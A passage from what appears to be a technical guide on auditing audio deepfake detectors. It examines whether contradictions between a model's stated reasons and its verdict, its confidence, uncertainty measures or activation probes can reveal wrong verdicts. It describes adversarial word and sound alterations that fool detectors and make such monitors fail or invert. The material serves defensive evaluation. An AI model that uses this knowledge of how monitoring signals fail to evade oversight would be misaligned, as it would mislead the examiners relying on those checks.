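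Xiao and Dang measured how ordinary processing can bias a verdict toward genuine or fake. Before they trained the model on processed examples of both genuine and fake speech, raising the volume by 10 decibels until the peaks clipped (hit the loudest level the file can store) made 15.6% of genuine clips from one collection look fake. Half a second of digital silence did the same to 12.4%. Cutting the low frequencies let 11.6% to 26.8% of fakes pass as genuine, depending on the collection. The added training reduced all of these errors, though clipping still made 8.4% of genuine clips look fake.

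Xiao and Dang check their model's statements against software measurements of noise, level and clipping, which can also test the innocent explanation. If the dismissal recording is loud and heavily clipped, that could explain the conflict without forgery. The auditor could then process known genuine recordings in the same way and see how often the detector's reasons contradict its verdicts. If the recording is clean, a poor signal is a less likely explanation, although compression may have left traces that the three measurements miss.

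This check can't show that a recording is genuine, because a forger can add noise to hide the marks of a synthesiser, and the noise will measure the same no matter who added it.

### How much one contradiction is worth

The likelihood ratio of conflict is dissonance divided by the rate of conflict among correct verdicts. *SARA* does not report the rate among correct verdicts, but its published figures are enough to estimate it.

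The estimate needs the share of verdicts that are wrong after the alteration, *w*. Original accuracy, OC, is the share of verdicts that were right before the alteration. The attack success rate, ASR, is taken here as the share of those right verdicts that the alteration turned into wrong ones. The verdicts still right afterwards are therefore OC × (1 − ASR), and

*w* = 1 − OC × (1 − ASR)

This assumes that verdicts already wrong before the alteration stay wrong. Now let *D* be dissonance and *f* the rate of conflict among right verdicts. Overall conflict is one minus coherence, and it comes partly from wrong verdicts and partly from right ones:

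1 − coherence = *w* × *D* + (1 − *w*) × *f*

Solving for the unknown rate gives

*f* = (1 − coherence − *w* × *D*) ÷ (1 − *w*)

and the likelihood ratio is *D* ÷ *f*.

Phi-4's original accuracy was 88.8%. With background noise, the attack success rate was 44.8%, coherence was 72.1% and dissonance was 41.3%.

1. Verdicts still right: 0.888 × 0.552 = 0.490, so *w* = 0.510.
2. Overall conflict: 1 − 0.721 = 0.279.
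3. Conflict from wrong verdicts: 0.510 × 0.413 = 0.211.
4. Conflict from right verdicts: 0.279 − 0.211 = 0.068.
5. Rate among right verdicts: 0.068 ÷ 0.490 = 0.14.
6. Likelihood ratio: 0.413 ÷ 0.14 = about 3.0.

The cruder method gives 2.4 because it treats the success rate alone as the share of wrong verdicts, which leaves out the 11.2% of verdicts that were wrong before anyone added noise.

The same steps give very different answers for other models and recordings. The last two columns are estimates.

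| Model and recordings | Verdicts wrong | Conflict when wrong | Conflict when right | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, background noise | 51% | 41.3% | 14% | 3.0 |
| Gemma, unaltered | 23% | 85.8% | 15% | 5.8 |
| Gemma, loudness and echo changed ("Shape Space") | 60% | 78.2% | 39% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2-Audio, words changed, American female voice | 28% | 9.6% | 24% | 0.4 |

Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong before the auditor looks at the reasons. A reason that contradicts the verdict raises the chance that the verdict is wrong to about 23% at Gemma's ratio of 5.8, to 14% at Phi-4's 3.0 and to 10% at 2.0. At Qwen2-Audio's 0.4, it lowers the chance to about 2%.

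#### How far to trust the estimates

Gemma's results for the American female voice fit the formula. Every verdict there was wrong, so overall conflict should equal dissonance, and both are 4.7%. Granite's figures for the American male voice are inconsistent, because under the formula its right verdicts would have to conflict with their reasons more than 1,700% of the time. The other ratios could contain smaller errors of the same kind that go unnoticed.

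The estimates are also unreliable where few verdicts remain correct. Phi-4 was right on only about 4% of the altered clips in the American female voice, so a small rounding difference there changes the result a lot. Each ratio describes a single reason about one aspect of the speech, averaged over the six aspects, rather than a whole analysis.

Mistakes by the judge that labels the reasons are a smaller worry here, because random errors can hide a signal but not reverse it. If the judge mislabels 5% of reasons at random, it blurs the difference between right and wrong verdicts and pulls every ratio towards 1. Correcting for that would raise Phi-4's ratio from 3.0 to about 4.0 and lower Qwen2-Audio's from 0.4 to about 0.25.

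### When the alarm inverts

A ratio below 1 means that conflict is more common when the verdict is right, so an auditor who treats conflict as an alarm will find fewer errors than one who picks the same number of files at random. At Qwen2-Audio's estimated rates, 1,000 recordings produce 276 wrong verdicts and 724 right ones. An alarm based on one reason flags about 26 of the wrong verdicts and 172 of the right ones. Only 13% of the flagged files contain an error, compared with 28% of files picked at random.

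Other models share Qwen2-Audio's result. In the word test, the ratio can be estimated for 14 of the 16 combinations of model and voice, and it is below 1 in nine of those. Granite's ratios are the lowest, at about 0.2 for all three of its usable voices. Phi-4 is the only model whose ratio never falls below 1, but its ratios are never much above 1. In the sound test, 11 of the 12 ratios are above 1. The exception is Granite after changes to timing, at about 0.7.

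One plausible mechanism is that word changes alter the detector's reasons before they alter its verdict. Every clip in the word test was synthetic, so the right verdict was always "fake". If a fake were gradually reworded to sound more natural to the detector, the reasons and the verdict would at first both point to "fake". Some of the reasons would then start to describe natural speech while the verdict stayed the same, producing conflict alongside a right answer. Finally the verdict would change too, and the conflict would disappear just as the answer became wrong. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why the ratios fall below 1 mainly in the word test.

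Reversing the rule and treating agreement as the warning would hardly help. For Qwen2-Audio in the same voice, a supporting reason accompanies about 90% of wrong verdicts and 76% of right ones, so it is only about 1.2 times as common with wrong verdicts. The auditor would also need to know that someone had altered the wording, which is usually part of what is in dispute. In the dismissal case, the wording and the sound could both be altered, because a forger who writes the script can choose the words freely, and a phone and a messaging app will degrade the sound. *SARA* tested the two kinds of alteration separately.

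#### Which side of a conflict is right

When there are only two possible labels and a model's reason contradicts its verdict, either the reason or the verdict points to the wrong label, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Research on other models gives conflicting advice on this question.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four models that reason about images, rewarding correct answers, and had GPT-5 check whether each answer matched the conclusion of the reasoning before it. When the two differed, the answer was correct more often than the conclusion. They attribute this to training that rewarded the answer and left the reasoning largely unsupervised, so a model could learn shortcuts to the right answer that do not appear in its reasoning.

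This is a reason not to overrule a verdict merely because the reasons point the other way. It is weaker support for an inverted alarm, because when a verdict conflicts with its reasons, it can be right more often than they are and still be wrong more often than a verdict without conflict. Cao and colleagues also found that accuracy tended to improve when further training made the models more consistent, which suggests that conflict and error often go together on those tasks.

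Xiao and Dang's results with their audio model suggest the opposite, though they compared the model's immediate answer with the decision it reached after writing its reasons. They tested it on 500 synthetic clips from generators that were not in its training data. Their published accuracies imply that the two answers differed on 64 clips and that the reasoned decision was right on 61 of them. On 500 clips of public figures collected from the internet, the two differed on only seven, and the immediate answer was right on five. Reasoning helped most on unfamiliar fakes and on fakes with only a short synthetic stretch, where the model had to search the recording piece by piece.

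When a detector's reasons conflict with its verdict, an auditor can't use a general rule to decide which to trust more. The only good guide is the detector's record on labelled recordings like the disputed one.

### How panic weakens the alarm

When the team changed loudness and echo, Gemma's overall conflict rate doubled from 31% to 62%, but its ratio fell from 5.8 to 2.0, making conflict a weaker sign of a wrong verdict. The ratio fell mainly because conflict among right verdicts rose from an estimated 15% to 39%. Among wrong verdicts, it fell from 85.8% to 78.2%.

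Much of what looks like panic in Gemma's scores comes from more frequent mistakes. When Gemma's verdict was wrong, its reasons nearly always contradicted it, so a rise in errors lowered coherence. If right and wrong verdicts had each conflicted with their reasons as often as on clean audio, the rise in errors from 23% to 60% would have cut coherence from 69.1% to about 43%. Measured coherence was 37.6%, so only about 5 points of the drop reflect a change in how Gemma's reasons related to its verdicts.

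Granite and Qwen2-Audio show the same pattern less strongly. Granite's rate of conflict among right verdicts roughly doubled, from about 11% to 25%, and the ratio fell for both models after every kind of sound change. Phi-4 again behaved differently. Its right verdicts stayed about as coherent as before while its wrong ones became much less so, and its ratio rose under all three sound changes, to about 4 when loudness and echo changed. The silent alarm should work this way, but it did so for only one of the four models, and an auditor could not have identified that model in advance from the published figures.

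#### Whether the form of the conflict helps

*SARA*'s averages cannot show an auditor whether a model reversed its analysis or was confused, a distinction that might help in recognising panic. A model that gives six reasons for "fake" and then writes "real" has made a clean reversal, while one that gives three reasons for each label and then picks one looks confused. An average of 50% conflict could mean that every analysis was evenly split or that half of them contradicted the verdict from start to finish.

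In *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, Santano (2026) built a tool for this kind of finer reading and tried it on text models in safety tests. The tool uses a language model as a judge to sort inconsistent reasoning into six types. In a "reasoning reversal", the answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. The two types closest to panic are "contradictory reasoning", which supports incompatible conclusions before any answer appears, and "apparent confusion", which leads to no conclusion.

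The panic-like types were also the hardest to recognise. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was tested on 60 transcripts with known labels, and most of the inconsistent ones had been edited by hand. It correctly classified 75% of the reversals but only half of the confused examples and none of the contradictory ones. Santano had first tried a smaller model, which did worse. The set holds only four or five examples of each panic-like type, so these rates are rough. They still suggest that a judge can notice that reasons and answer disagree more reliably than it can identify the kind of disagreement.

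Santano also found plenty of inconsistency with no attacker involved. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate was 1% on open-ended moral questions and 26% on multiple-choice questions about the stages of a model's training. The likely cause is the answer format, since some models seem to shorten or skip their reasoning when they must answer with a single letter. A forensic verdict of "real" or "fake" is just as constrained. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a detector contradicts itself on routine files before treating one contradiction as a sign of strain.

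### A detector trained on reasons and confidence

Nguyen and colleagues tried a more flexible approach than counting contradictions. They trained classifiers to decide from the model's output alone whether someone had altered a recording. The inputs were the model's confidence, the agreement between its verdict and its reasons on each aspect, and its perception scores. The study defines perception scores for each model, not each recording, so any information specific to a recording must come from the confidence and the reasons. The data covered 87,560 samples from 35 combinations of model and attack.

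The best classifier, LightGBM, combines many small decision trees. It reached an F1 score of 77.6% on all alterations together, 87.1% on word changes alone and 77.0% on sound changes alone. The higher score on word changes is surprising because they disturb coherence less. So the output may contain a pattern that a trained classifier can use even where the conflict alarm inverts.

These scores are hard to judge because the study does not report what share of the samples came from altered recordings. A classifier that labels every sample altered gets an F1 of 67% if half the samples are altered and 87% if 77% of them are. The result for word changes could therefore be strong, or little better than labeling every sample altered.

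If half the samples were altered, the overall result would correspond to catching 78% of altered recordings with a false alarm rate of about 24%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.3. That is no better than the ratio for a single contradicting reason from Phi-4 in its better conditions.

The classifier also detects whether a recording was altered, while the auditor needs to know whether the model's verdict is wrong. About half of the audio attacks left the model's verdict correct, so a flag on one of those recordings would be a false alarm for the auditor even though the classifier had correctly detected the alteration. Nor is the classifier trained to spot when a model is wrong about an unaltered fake from a new generator.

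The classifier did worse when the team repeated the experiment with models that had learned from analyses written by Audio Flamingo 3 instead of Qwen2-Audio. Without retraining, its F1 score dropped to 53.7%, which is lower than flagging everything would score on an evenly split set. It had apparently learned how one family of analyses reads when something is wrong, and this did not transfer to the other family. Nguyen and colleagues suggest training the classifier on output that matches the target model's. An auditor would therefore need to collect altered and unaltered examples from the exact detector in use, and probably do so again after an update.

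#### Why confidence points both ways

To see which inputs mattered, the team fitted a logistic regression, a simpler model that gives each input a weight. Confidence had a weight of 1.37 for word changes and -0.78 for sound changes, so higher confidence was a sign of altered words and lower confidence a sign of altered sound.

The difference probably comes from how each alteration is made. Noise and echo make a recording less like the speech the model learned from without favouring either label, so the model divides its probability more evenly between "real" and "fake". A word attack adds no noise, and its search through synonyms tends to keep wordings that move the model firmly towards the wrong label, so the model can end up more certain than it was about the original. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the effect could partly come from a different mix of verdicts in the altered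 and unaltered clips.

An auditor who treats low confidence as the only warning will miss altered words, and one who applies a single simple rule to all alterations will blur the difference between the effects of altered words and sound changes. In the pooled regression, the weight on confidence was 0.54, so a confident verdict looks suspicious however the recording was altered. That is backwards for sound changes. Decision trees can learn that both very high and rather low confidence are suspicious when other signs are present, which may partly explain why LightGBM scored 77.6% on the combined data and logistic regression only 62.6%.

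An auditor could learn more from conflict and confidence together than from either alone. In both regressions, an alteration was more likely when there was a contradiction about prosody, by about 4 percentage points for altered words and 2.5 for altered sound. When there is a conflict, low confidence could point to a noisy or altered recording, and high confidence to altered words. But the effects are small. Raising confidence from 90% to 99% makes altered wording only about 2 percentage points more likely. Most correct verdicts also have high confidence and supporting reasons, so treating that combination as suspicious would send too many of them to review.

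The combination also has the same weakness as its parts. *Watching the Wrong Thing* points out that, for audio detectors in use, sending doubtful cases to a human assumes that the model's confidence, or some other internal signal, stays trustworthy when the model is under stress. The sign change in *SARA* is an example of that assumption failing.

### What conflict and silence can each mean

The absence of conflict is least informative when an explanation depends on a verdict that already exists. *Explaining Without Forgetting* (2026) connects existing detectors of face-video deepfakes to a language model that explains the result. On unfamiliar datasets, with three of the detectors, the combined system repeated between 82% and 98% of the detector's wrong verdicts, so a buyer who reads its fluent explanation has not obtained a second opinion. The study includes the caveat that its results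 don't establish whether the wording of an explanation reflects the detector's evidence.

Agreement is what an auditor should expect from a sound verdict, from a misled model, and from an explainer that follows its detector.

| What the auditor sees | What it can mean | What could help to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | The verdict is wrong and the reasons point to the correct label, as with Phi-4 in noise (ratio about 3.0) | The detector's rates of conflict on labelled recordings of similar quality |
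| Conflict | The verdict is right and altered words have swayed only the reasons, as with Qwen2-Audio (ratio about 0.4) | Tests on reworded fakes; high confidence is a weak hint |
| Conflict | The recording is poor, and the verdict may be right or wrong | Measurements of noise, level and clipping; known genuine speech degraded in the same way |
| Conflict | The judge misread a reason, or the model often contradicts itself when it must give a one-word answer | A second judge; the rate of conflict on routine files |
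| Silence | The verdict is right and the reasons support it | Evidence from outside the model |
| Silence | The model is misled, as Gemma was with 95.3% coherence and every verdict wrong | Evidence from outside the model; a different detector |
| Silence | The explanation follows the verdict, right or wrong | Documentation of how the tool produces its explanations |

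## Using the model's own confidence and uncertainty

The reliability of the 97% figure in the dismissal case depends on how the detector computes it and whether anyone has compared such figures with results on similar recordings.

### How a detector arrives at 97%

The last layer of a typical detector produces two numbers, one for "real" and one for "fake". A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two labels, only the gap *g* between the higher and the lower number matters:

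Confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*g*))

The detector calculates its confidence from the gap between its scores for the two classes. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 3.5 gives 97% and a gap of 7 gives 99.9%. Training widens the gap on the training recordings, but the gap can be just as wide on a recording unlike any of them. The detector also cannot report that a recording resembles neither class.

In *FADEL*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) blame softmax for making fake-audio detectors overconfident on unfamiliar attacks. Their detector estimates a distribution over the possible probabilities that a recording is fake, and this distribution can stay wide when there is little evidence. The detector's average uncertainty closely tracked its error rate across different kinds of synthetic speech. But that result compares groups of fakes, and an auditor needs the relationship to hold for single recordings.

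An audio language model applies softmax to its whole vocabulary, so one measure of its confidence is the probability it assigns to the word "real" when it gives its verdict. If someone asks how sure it is, it can also write "97%", but that number is generated text and may not match the probability.

### Calibration and ranking

A detector is calibrated if about 97% of its verdicts at 97% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error groups verdicts by similar confidence and averages the gap between the stated confidence and the share that were right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. For a verdict at 97%, the squared difference is 0.0009 if it is right and 0.94 if it is wrong. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

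Confidence estimates can be useful for ranking cases even when they are poorly calibrated. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometry. Its average estimate for the 87 conjectures in the main analysis was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yet the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates were a fair guide to which problems to try first. An auditor could use a score like this to decide which files to review first, but not as a probability.

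Temperature scaling, a common fix for miscalibrated confidence, divides every gap between logits by a constant chosen on labelled recordings. Dividing by 2 turns 97% confidence into 85%. With two labels, this doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so the AUROC stays the same. If wrong verdicts come with as much confidence as right ones, temperature scaling cannot separate them.

*From Scores to Evidence* (2026), a study of speech deepfakes, found most of the miscalibration near the top of the score range, where an examiner is most tempted to rely on the number. A newer model's confidence is not necessarily more reliable. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured a Brier score of 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which did worse than Google's previous generation.

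Even a calibrated 97% probability that a recording is genuine depends on the base rate of genuine recordings in the calibration data, so it is not a likelihood ratio. A probability of 97% means odds of 32 to 1. If half of the calibration recordings were genuine, the verdict contributed a factor of 32. If 90% were genuine, the odds were already 9 to 1 and the verdict contributed a factor of only 3.6. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) describes how to convert a detector's scores into log-likelihood ratios, using a mapping fitted on labelled recordings. The examiner can then report the weight of the evidence and leave the base rate to whoever decides the case.

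### Ambiguous evidence and unfamiliar evidence

A detector can be uncertain about a recording for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the recording itself. For example, three muffled words recorded through a wall may not contain enough information to show whether the voice is synthetic, however well trained the detector is. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the detector's training. A clean recording from last month's voice generator may contain clear traces of synthesis that the detector has never encountered, and more training data would help. A single softmax score does not distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

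Comparing several versions of the same detector can separate them. Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, used two measures based on entropy, which is highest when a probability is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. For a probability *p* of "real":

H(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

Predictive uncertainty = H(average *p*)

Model uncertainty = H(average *p*) − average of H(*p*)

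Suppose two versions of a model both give an item a 50% probability of being genuine. Predictive uncertainty is 0.69, the maximum, and model uncertainty is zero, because both outputs show the same ambiguity in the evidence. If one version gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and predictive uncertainty is still 0.69. But each version's entropy is 0.06, so model uncertainty is 0.64. If both versions give 99% to a fake, predictive uncertainty falls to 0.06 and model uncertainty to zero, so neither measure distinguishes the error from a correct verdict given with the same confidence.

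There are several ways to obtain the versions. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, with a random part of it switched off each time. A Bayesian neural network replaces each fixed weight with a range of plausible values and draws from that range on every run. An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks, which takes far more computation. In the study of face-video detectors by Sharma and colleagues, 20 dropout runs over about 40,000 test samples took 18 to 35 minutes per detector design, while training an ensemble of five took 20 to 45 hours. For language models, the usual method is to sample several answers and check whether they mean the same thing.

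All of these methods measure how much the verdict depends on the particular network or run. Distance from the training data is a different kind of measure. Just before its verdict, a detector has reduced the recording to a list of features, *h*. The Mahalanobis distance compares these with the average features of the training data, μ, allowing through the matrix Σ for how widely the features vary and how they vary together:

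Distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

With one feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a recording at 16 has a distance of 3. A large distance indicates that a recording is unfamiliar, but the verdict can still be correct. A genuine phone call can be far from the training data, and a good fake can be close to it.

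### Confidence in two audio detectors

The 2026 audit of two audio detectors, AASIST and SSL-AASIST, tested whether confidence falls when a verdict is wrong. Both detectors take about four seconds of sound, reduce it to 160 numbers and compute the two scores from those. They share a design for combining evidence across frequencies and over time, but AASIST starts from 70 fixed frequency filters, while SSL-AASIST starts from XLS-R, a speech network with about 300 million parameters, pretrained on 436,000 hours of speech.

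Both detectors learned to recognise fakes by training on ASVspoof 2019, so the audit used that collection as familiar data and the later ASVspoof 5 as unfamiliar data. It also attacked the detectors with small changes to the sound, calculated from their weights, and compared each attack with random noise of equal energy. The attacks flipped AASIST's verdict on 91.9% of the clips, while the noise flipped it on 0.09%, so the size of the change does not explain the errors.

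On familiar data without attacks, confidence predicted the detectors' errors better than their activations did. For AASIST, confidence had an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.659 for the best activation monitor. This contradicted the audit's hypothesis that confidence would be a poor guide to errors and activations a better one.

On the new corpus, the AUROC for confidence fell to 0.656. Nearly all the errors were genuine clips that the detectors classified as fake, so the audit repeated the calculation within the class where most errors occurred. Its breakdown by class gives a slightly different overall figure for AASIST on familiar data, 0.947.

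| Detector and corpus | Wrong verdicts | Class with most errors | AUROC, all clips | AUROC, that class only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 102 | Fake (99%) | 0.947 | 0.893 |
| SSL-AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 7 | Fake | 0.916 | 0.841 |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 766 | Genuine (92%) | 0.656 | 0.339 |
| SSL-AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 576 | Genuine (100%) | 0.866 | 0.582 |

AASIST rejected about 70% of the genuine clips in the new corpus. The figure of 0.339 means that when a wrongly rejected genuine clip is paired with a correctly accepted one, AASIST's confidence is higher for the wrong verdict about two thirds of the time. The audit concludes that reviewing only low-confidence verdicts would catch almost none of these errors.

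The reversal occurs because confidence measures how far a score lies from the threshold. Scores for genuine speech in the new corpus shifted as a whole towards "fake". Most of those clips were therefore misclassified with high confidence, while the correctly classified ones tended to lie close to the threshold, where confidence is low.

#### Why the figure within one class matters

Suppose a detector correctly labels six fake clips, each with at least 95% confidence. It also correctly accepts two genuine clips, at 70% and 65% confidence, and wrongly rejects two others, at 90% and 85%. Pairing each wrong verdict with each right one gives 16 pairs. The wrong verdict has lower confidence in the 12 pairs that include a fake and higher confidence in the four that contain only genuine clips. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the wrong verdict has lower confidence, so it is 12/16, or 0.75,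 for all the clips and zero for the genuine ones. A reviewer who starts with the least confident verdict checks both accepted clips before reaching an error.

Adding easy fakes raises the overall AUROC without improving the ranking of the genuine clips. With 60 fakes instead of six, the AUROC rises to 0.97, but the reviewer still opens the same two correct verdicts first. A vendor could therefore report an excellent overall AUROC that depends mostly on the mix of clips in its test. Calculating the AUROC within one class avoids this problem.

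An auditor with a live case knows the verdict but not the true class, so the AUROC within each verdict is also worth requesting. In the example, the two wrong "fake" verdicts have lower confidence than all six right ones. The audit does not report AUROC within each verdict, but its error counts and rates imply a test of 1,000 genuine and 1,000 fake clips, which is enough information to estimate it. Among "fake" verdicts on the new corpus, the estimated AUROC is about 0.99 for SSL-AASIST and between 0.72 and 0.84 for AASIST.

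SSL-AASIST's confidence still separated its wrong "fake" verdicts from its right ones, but only at extreme values. On the new corpus, the threshold between the classes was a probability of about 0.0003 that a clip is genuine, so a clip that the detector labels fake with 99.9% confidence falls on the genuine side. Nobody could tell this from the confidence figure alone, and finding the right threshold requires labelled recordings from the new source.

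The detector labelled the dismissal recording "real", so the direction of the shift matters. When half the clips in the new corpus were fake, 43% of AASIST's "fake" verdicts were wrong, compared with 18% of its "real" verdicts. A newer voice generator could shift the scores the other way and make "real" the less reliable verdict. Both collections contain studio-quality speech, so the audit does not show how reliable the confidence scores are on phone recordings.

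#### Why successful attacks are a circular test

The audit first judged confidence only on attacks that had succeeded, which made confidence look useless. If an attacker raises the "real" probability of six fake clips to 99% and of four others to 30%, only the first six count as successful attacks. Confidence is high on every error in that group, but the clips were selected because their scores crossed the threshold, so the test chose its cases using the same score it was evaluating.

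The author corrected this by analysing ordinary errors and errors caused by attacks, both separately and together. An auditor who reads that confidence fails under attack should check whether the test included failed attacks and ordinary errors. The circular test shows only that an attacker who can push the score far enough makes confidence misleading on that recording. It does not show how confidence performs on recordings that nobody has attacked.

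### Uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar fakes

Kose and colleagues tested whether estimating uncertainty from many runs instead of one helps with unfamiliar fakes in face videos. They built Bayesian versions of several detectors, trained each on four of the five kinds of fake in the FaceForensics++ collection, and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the results for ResNet18, a small general-purpose image network.

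| Kind of fake left out of training | Accuracy | Predictive uncertainty | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 97.8% | 0.074 | 0.036 |
| Face2Face | 91.3% | 0.179 | 0.139 |
| Neural Textures | 70.9% | 0.252 | 0.151 |
| FaceShifter | 46.8% | 0.246 | 0.142 |
| FaceSwap | 18.3% | 0.193 | 0.090 |

Uncertainty was lowest on the fakes that the detector handled best, so it is somewhat informative. But it was almost the same for Face2Face and FaceSwap, even though 9% of the verdicts were wrong for Face2Face and 82% for FaceSwap. Model uncertainty, which should rise on unfamiliar material, was lower for FaceSwap than for Face2Face. On these averages, an alarm set to fire above 0.2 would flag Neural Textures and FaceShifter but miss FaceSwap, the worst case. Kose and colleagues conclude that uncertainty correlates strongly with performance on unseen generators, which is hard to reconcile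 with the FaceSwap result.

Obtaining the uncertainty estimate can also change the detector. Converting EfficientNet, a larger network, to a Bayesian version lowered its accuracy on all five kinds of fake combined from 99.4% to 90.9%. FakeCatcher, which looks for signs of blood flow in the face, lost less than half a percentage point. If an examiner uses the ordinary version for the verdict and the Bayesian version for the uncertainty, the uncertainty estimate describes a different model from the one that produced the verdict.

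To compare more measures, Sharma and colleagues trained 11 detector designs on FaceForensics++ and tested them on two other collections, CelebDF and DFDC. The table shows the average correlation between each measure and the detectors' errors, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none.

| Measure | What it captures | FaceForensics++ | CelebDF | DFDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | How unusual the confidence is compared with a separate set of labelled cases | 0.405 | 0.083 | −0.040 |
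| Aleatoric | How close the average probability over 20 runs is to 50% | 0.329 | 0.051 | −0.015 |
| Calibration | How far confidence falls short of 100% after temperature scaling | 0.301 | 0.047 | −0.015 |
| Epistemic | How much the probability varies over the 20 runs | 0.240 | 0.051 | −0.005 |
| Distance | How far the features lie from the training data | 0.086 | 0.155 | 0.011 |

Outside the familiar collection, the four measures based on the detector's output lost more than 90% of their correlation with errors. Distance lost only 2.9% on average, and the study calls it the only stable signal. But that average combines an improvement on CelebDF with a near-total loss on DFDC. Even the best of the three correlations, 0.155, explains about 2% of the variation in errors. On familiar data, the correlation ranged from −0.281 to 0.406 across detector designs, so in some detectors greater distance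 went with fewer errors.

DFDC also shows the problem with errors that fall in one class. All 11 designs labelled every video in it as fake, so every error was on a genuine video. Predicting errors therefore meant telling genuine videos from fake ones, which the detectors had already failed to do.

Combining the measures helped on familiar data, where the combined score predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.850, but the AUROC was 0.590 on CelebDF. In seven of the 11 designs, the combined score was negatively correlated with errors on at least one new collection, so wrong verdicts there tended to look more certain than right ones. The other four designs had correlations of at most 0.044 on DFDC. A buyer could not have picked the better designs in advance, because a design's correlation on familiar data was unrelated to its correlation on new data.

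Newer methods look for disagreement inside the detector. *Uncertainty-Aware Deepfake Detection via Multi-View Structural Learning* (Farooq, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines several kinds of evidence separately and raises its uncertainty when they conflict. The team reports better calibration on unfamiliar datasets. Like any measure of agreement, this method offers no protection if a new generator's fakes look real on every kind of evidence.

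These results support a strict rule for casework. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026), a study of forensic voice examination, recommends that a laboratory first establish whether the disputed recording falls within the conditions under which it validated the detector. If the laboratory cannot obtain representative test data, the study recommends leaving the recording's origin inconclusive.

### Language models that are wrong with high certainty

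Audio language models may have the same weakness, although most of the evidence comes from text. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with ordinary changes to the wording of the prompt. Between 9% and 43% of the resulting errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. The team had set the threshold for high certainty where it best separated right answers from wrong ones, so poor placement does not explain the result.

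Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. In the base version of Mistral, a small open model, about 20% of errors had a probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-trained version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. The detectors in *SARA* are built on instruction-trained models, so an auditor should not assume that a threshold suited to one version of a model will suit another.

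A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three exam answers to their writers' ages and genders. Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average stated confidence of 67%, while DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average stated confidence of 88%. In five of the six models, stated confidence was unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Lee chose the texts because they run against stereotypes, and three texts cannot establish a general error rate. But the task resembles a forensic question about authorship, and auditors who reviewed only answers with stated confidence below 80% would have checked mostly those from the better model.

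Two models can also state the same confidence but differ in accuracy. On a chart-reading test in Sánchez (2026), *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, two models both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.3%.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not expose errors that it makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question and separated the errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of sampled answers differ, detected the varying errors of Llama 3.1 8B on science questions with an AUROC of 0.882. On the repeated errors, its AUROC was 0.461, slightly worse than guessing. Larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones.

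Written reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning switched on and off. On a set of four-option science questions, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers from the smaller model matched from 65% to 77%. In that model, a high answer probability also changed from a sign of correctness to a sign of error when reasoning was on. An auditor who asks a detector to explain its verdicts therefore cannot rely on a confidence test done without explanations. When a detector can answer only "real" or "fake", any two wrong verdicts on the same recording are identical, so repeated runs show only how often the verdict changes.

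A different model is a more promising check than more runs of the same one. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer every time, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Detectors trained on the same collection of fakes may share more of their mistakes than these two language models did. An auditor would therefore need to measure the overlap on labelled recordings before treating agreement between detectors as confirmation.

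## Reading conflict from a model's activations

A detector computes its confidence from two scores at the end of a network. If the network's many earlier activations hold traces of a forgery even when the detector answers "real", an auditor could read them and compare them with the verdict.

The method can help only if evidence of the truth survives inside a fooled model. If that evidence disappears in the first few layers, measuring later layers cannot recover it.

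### How probes and distance monitors work

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads one layer of a larger network. An auditor would build and use one in four steps:

1. Run labelled recordings through the detector and save the activations *h* that each one produces at the chosen layer.
2. Find a weight for each activation, and a constant *b*, that make the weighted sum high for fakes and low for genuine speech. The detector itself does not change.
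3. Test the probe on labelled recordings that played no part in step 2.
4. Run the disputed recording through the detector, apply the probe, and compare its answer with the verdict.

With *w* for the list of weights, the usual formula turns the weighted sum into a probability:

Probability of fake = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*w*·*h* + *b*)))

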